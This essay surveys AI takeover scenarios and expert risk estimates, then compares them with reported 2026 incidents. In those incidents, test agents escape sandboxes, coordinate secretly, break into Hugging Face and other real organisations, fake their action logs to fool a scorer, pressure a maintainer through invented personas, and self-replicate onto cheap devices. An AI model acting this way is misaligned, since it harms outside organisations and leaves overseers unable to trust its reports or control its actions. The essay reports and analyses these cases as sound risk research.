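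Three of the five scenarios involved misaligned AI. In the one labelled "Superintelligence", a single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. The other two were both parts of Christiano's 2019 post. The remaining scenarios were deliberate misuse and a war that AI made worse.

The median answers for the five scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. For the three misaligned-AI scenarios combined, the median respondent gave 50%. (Medians of separate answers don't have to add up to the median of the total.)

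Respondents disagreed a lot despite these similar medians. The middle half of answers for "Superintelligence" ran from 5% to 20%, and every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent. Respondents were also not very sure of their own answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (random guessing) to 6 (complete certainty). 69% said they now found the "Superintelligence" scenario less likely than when they first entered the field, though Clarke, Carlier and Schuett noted that some may have come to think that another catastrophe would happen first.

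The survey had no direct question about integration, but the answers about each scenario give a rough indication of respondents' views. "Superintelligence" is the closest to a low-integration story, and both parts of Christiano's post assume that people have deployed AI widely. The mean answer for each of the five scenarios was between 15% and 18%. Means can be added, so Christiano's two parts together got at least 30%, nearly twice as much as "Superintelligence". This is weak evidence that respondents leaned towards stories with more integration. The scenarios don't correspond exactly to levels of integration, because a sudden superintelligence could also emerge in a highly automated economy.

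*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* also left its definition of an AI catastrophe unclear. A commenter pointed out that the definition seemed to include a nuclear war that a well-aligned AI could have prevented, had one been built. The survey's designers had meant to include such cases but admitted that they should have said so. Filan, a respondent, remembered being unsure what to count. The designers advised readers to treat the results cautiously.

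Everyone in the sample worked on AI safety or governance, and the choice of experts can affect the answers. Scott Alexander's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a survey from 2012–2014 in which people in philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, while ordinary technical researchers put it at around 7%. The research group AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction from human-level AI was apparently 5–10%. Neither survey's estimates distinguish an AI that waits for robot armies from one that strikes with what it can steal.

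Carlsmith (2021), in *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, estimated the probability of a chain of events in which people have strong incentives to build and deploy capable planning systems, some of these systems seek power in ways nobody intended, and together they permanently disempower humanity. He put the chance of this happening by 2070 at about 5%, then raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. He focused less than some earlier writers on very rapid progress or on a single dominant actor.

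## How the assumptions compare with the world of 2026

When Carlsmith raised his estimate in 2022, AI agents that broke into real companies on their own initiative existed only in fiction. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models did this during tests. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, had also disclosed failed attempts by agents it was testing. These incidents are the best evidence so far about the low-integration routes. The evidence about the high-integration routes is mostly about how much work people now give to AI.

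### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several models could attack software. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, but the agents managed to reach the internet and communicate with one another, which OpenAI had not intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Over the following week they also gained administrator access to a research cluster on OpenAI's own network.

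Investigators from Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

Many of these agents had an impossible task. They soon found a way to produce the right answer anyway, but they believed an automated scorer would check how they had got it. Most of the attackers wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. The scorer OpenAI used did not check how agents got their answers, so the attacks could not have improved their results.

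In Christiano's 2021 story, machines corrupt the sensors because training has rewarded them for good-looking results. The agents did something similar on a much smaller scale. They experimented with faking the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators read contained faked entries. These were small tests. The agents meant to deceive the scorer, not people, but people rely on the same records.

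The investigators also had far more text than they could read, so they used an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse most of it. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and his colleagues did not catch it lying about its findings, but they could not rule out that it had. Christiano's inspectors face the same difficulty once their watchdogs are AI systems. In 2026, people could still check samples by hand, and the agents usually wrote out their reasoning in words.

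### Few agents refused

Ngo hoped that AI systems would have reason to police one another. At the height of the attack, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board joined in, and many recognised that the attack went beyond their task. A few refused, and one vetoed a plan to email a researcher because it considered this social engineering (manipulating people to get access). But Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

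Some of the agents also ran experiments that would probably ruin their own task but would help the others learn about the scorer. In the simple calculation of when a system should join a takeover, each system joins only if it expects to gain. Some of these agents helped without expecting to gain anything, so cooperation may be easier for AI systems than that calculation implies.

This is only weak evidence against Ngo's view. About 95% of the attackers were copies of a single research model, so they had the same faults, and OpenAI had trained some of its agents to work together. Agents from competing companies, with different training, might have been more likely to report one another.

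### How long it took people to notice

The first note on a message board of this kind dates from 12 May. A team at OpenAI saw some of the activity in late May. On 27 June the staff on call traced an alarm to agents using a message board, but advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI rebuilt the affected system in early July, which happened to wipe the board, but agents had a new one running by 8 July. On 20 July, 69 days after the first note, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack.

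*AI 2027* assumes that somebody would eventually notice an escaped AI. People did notice these agents, but several saw part of what was happening before anyone understood it. OpenAI had logs and alarms and still took more than two months to understand it, which makes Clippy's hurry look even more mistaken.

Detection has probably improved since then. OpenAI already had a system that checks models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The company now requires such monitoring for many tests and training runs. It also delayed some of its most advanced training and restricted access to the research model.

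The incident also reached the US Senate. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) told a hearing on "rogue AI" that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had observed. Greenblatt had doubted that an incident without massive damage or deaths would bring a strong response, but this one prompted a leading company to slow some of its work. In the timing model, such a response raises *h*, the rate at which people catch an AI that waits, so an AI with a long-term plan would have done better to avoid the incident.

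### Smaller incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, the first in April. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. By the end of July, Anthropic had managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

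The breaches occurred in six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. In four of the six, an older model eventually recognised that its target was real and carried on. Another model, Mythos 5, wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation and published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. The newest model stopped once it realised that its target was real. Anthropic saw this as grounds for cautious optimism but acknowledged that three incidents were too few to show a trend.

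AISI found a much higher rate. It ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, after deliberately giving them internet access and switching off some safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, spread across ten runs. Another model took two of those actions, both in the same run, so the other nine runs must have involved Mythos 5. That is about a fifth of its 43 runs.

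The two rates mainly show how much an agent's behaviour depends on its circumstances. They don't mean that Mythos 5 tries to harm outsiders a fifth of the time. AISI's task was hard, and a mistake in some prompts made it look impossible to complete without breaking the rules. AISI also counted attempts, whereas Anthropic counted successful breaches.

In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who still refused the code. Clippy and U3 routinely deceive people, while this agent failed to deceive one careful person. However, AISI thought that several cases came close to succeeding. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of its first alert, but the activity had by then gone on for up to three days.

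The andreyex.ru article *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a second-hand account from November, describes a later experiment in which the firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. On 20 October, about 40 of them began probing the live website of the research group Epoch AI for administrators' passwords and other confidential material. When the researchers moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, some agents found the live site and went back to it. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

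### Survival, money, machines and aims

A low-integration takeover needs an AI that can keep running outside its developer's systems, pay for what it can't steal, affect the physical world and keep to a plan. The table compares the three best-documented incidents on these points.

| Incident | Survival outside | Money | Physical means | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Access to outside systems for a few days, while the agents themselves ran at OpenAI | None reported | None | To pass a test and help other agents pass |
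| Anthropic's three breaches | None, since no model copied itself out | One model tried to get some and failed | None | To finish the exercise |
| AISI's 122 runs | Accounts and notes that later agents used | None reported | None | To solve the challenge |

OpenAI's agents came closest to surviving. Each lasted only as long as its test run, and many of the most important ones stopped at the same moment on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended them. But later agents rediscovered the message board and adopted its methods, so the group's knowledge outlasted its members. That knowledge remained only on computers that OpenAI could switch off, just as OpenBrain can switch off Agent-4.

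None of the agents had anything like Clippy's stolen fortune. Mythos 5 tried to get only enough money to pay for a phone number, which it needed for an email account. It failed and found a free email provider instead.

Their aims were also short-term. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Many of OpenAI's agents went a little further and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group later. In a rough AI-made classification of 100 agents that joined the attack, 66 showed an interest in doing this. That resembles the influence-seeking in Part II of Christiano's 2019 post, but the agents were doing it for a test that would be over within days.

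Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, drew a more alarming conclusion. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she wrote that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. She was comparing how many agents cooperated, how ambitious they were and how much they deceived, not how many factories or weapons they had. She expected that within six months, leading agents would probably be able to set up and maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company. Such an operation could recruit later models, weaken monitoring and eventually control how the company builds AI.

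Cotra's route starts with little integration but depends on more of it later. The hidden agents gain control of the company because it hands them more and more of its work, and they can seize hard power because governments and armies may by then depend on their systems. This is close to the plot of *AI 2027*. A reader listed routes much like Greenblatt's, along with biological and nuclear attacks, and thought most of them would not be available within six months. Cotra also noted that the agents had not tried very hard to hide, though she thought they easily could have if they had been trying to fool human investigators.

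### Copies on cheap devices

Gwern's story needs an AI that can copy itself onto other people's machines. AISI has tested the separate skills this requires, such as obtaining computing power and installing a model on it. In controlled settings, models' success rate rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years.

An AI that often succeeds at each step of a job may still rarely complete the whole job. If copying itself took five steps and an AI had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all five about 8% of the time. But if it could make 50 independent attempts without being noticed, it would have about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The number of steps is invented, but the example shows that detection matters as much as skill, because a failed attempt protects people only if it leads them to stop the next one.

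In October 2026 Anthropic published self-replication tests that came closer to Gwern's plot. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that they involved cheap household devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes, which often have poor security. Small models could carry out the individual steps but struggled to complete the sequence. The larger Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete it in simplified tests with some of the security removed. Anthropic estimated that small models might complete it on their own by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. Mint's *From smart TVs to ovens* points out that the tests don't show that models are already doing this in the real world.

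Banyan Hill's *The AI That Refuses to Die*, an investment newsletter, reports that GLM-5.2 spread to all eight target devices in four out of five trials, but it installed a smaller model on them instead of copying itself, so the test did not show a model reproducing unaided. In another experiment, researchers split a model across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. The model produced 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second.

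At that speed, the 15 boxes would write about 236,000 tokens in the week or so that Clippy needs to train its successor. The transcripts of OpenAI's agents often ran to many millions of tokens, although much of that was text the agents had read. A billion such boxes could run about 67 million copies of the model, each very slow. Clippy's devices include much faster graphics chips, but the result supports the cryptography researcher's doubt that scattered machines could replace a data centre. An AI spread across household devices would be hard to delete but couldn't do much thinking with them.

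GLM-5.2 is also an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. The AI in a takeover story usually has to escape from its developer, but an open-weight model doesn't need to, and no company can recall every copy. The strongest models so far are not open, so their developers can still do what OpenAI did in July.

### Novices in a laboratory

The takeover in Clymer's story relies heavily on engineered disease, but the best experiment on whether AI helps people with laboratory biology found no clear benefit. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2% completed the main set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet.

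These percentages represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled a novice's chances, there would have been about ten successes against five, a difference that a trial of this size often couldn't distinguish from luck.

The models dated from mid-2025, so they were more than a year old by autumn 2026. The trial's use of novices matters even more. Someone who has never worked in a laboratory can fail through clumsiness or contaminated samples, whatever advice they get. An AI planning a takeover would have no reason to rely on such people, since it could deceive or pay trained technicians. The trial suggests that practical skill was still a serious obstacle for amateurs in 2025, but it provides almost no evidence about a superhuman AI that directs professionals.

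The stories' more exotic weapons, mirror life and nanomachines, still don't exist.

### How much people have handed over

The handover of research inside AI companies has moved fastest. By Anthropic's measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work. The figure is uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In both *AI 2027* and Clymer's story, AI has taken over its developer's research by the time people lose control. Claude's supervised role is well short of that, but given how much it grew in six months, Anthropic could plausibly reach the level in either story within a few years.

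Adoption in the wider economy is much further from what Christiano describes. The US Census Bureau found that 22% of American firms were using AI in July 2026. That figure counts a shop whose owner drafts emails with a chatbot the same as a firm that lets an agent run its accounts. In Christiano's stories, AI runs whole industries and people can't take the work back. If every chatbot had stopped working in 2026, many firms would have lost time and money, but most could have gone back to how they worked a few years earlier.

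Industrial integration has barely begun, since humanoid robots are still scarce and few of them do factory work.

The US armed forces already use leading AI models, mainly to handle information. In July 2025 the Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In December it opened GenAI.mil, which offers chatbots to about three million service members, civilian staff and contractors. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was used for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, among other national security uses. He said this in a public statement explaining why Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

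None of this amounts to the automated armies in Christiano's stories, or to Agent-5's place in the armed forces in 2028. People still give the orders, and they could stop using a model they distrusted. Clymer's story requires much less military integration, because U3 starts a war by fabricating intelligence. An AI that helps write intelligence assessments is already well placed to distort them, so an army could refuse to let AI control any weapons and still give it a way to influence how they are used.

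### Beyond the reach of tests

No existing test can reliably detect an AI with a patient, hidden aim. The misbehavior of OpenAI's agents showed up in their transcripts, but an AI like Agent-5 would behave well until it could safely misbehave, so its runs would look like the 141,000 in which Anthropic found nothing wrong. Wijk and his colleagues did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. AISI still can't say exactly when its agents knew their targets were real.

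Other assumptions can't be tested because the necessary conditions don't exist or would be too dangerous to create. Nobody can safely test whether an AI could start a war between major powers and keep it from going nuclear. Nobody has seen how AI systems from rival companies would behave if a joint takeover looked likely to succeed. No automated economy exists in which to test whether robots could keep power stations and chip plants running without people.

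The point of no return is just as hard to test. In July 2026 OpenAI was able to stop its agents because they ran on its own computers and no general or minister relied on them. That doesn't show what a government would do about an AI that was helping to plan the country's defence and had persuaded senior officials that it was loyal.

Cotra's forecast about hidden operations inside AI companies runs to about the end of February 2027. It may be difficult to tell whether she was right, because an AI that had set up such an operation would try to hide it.
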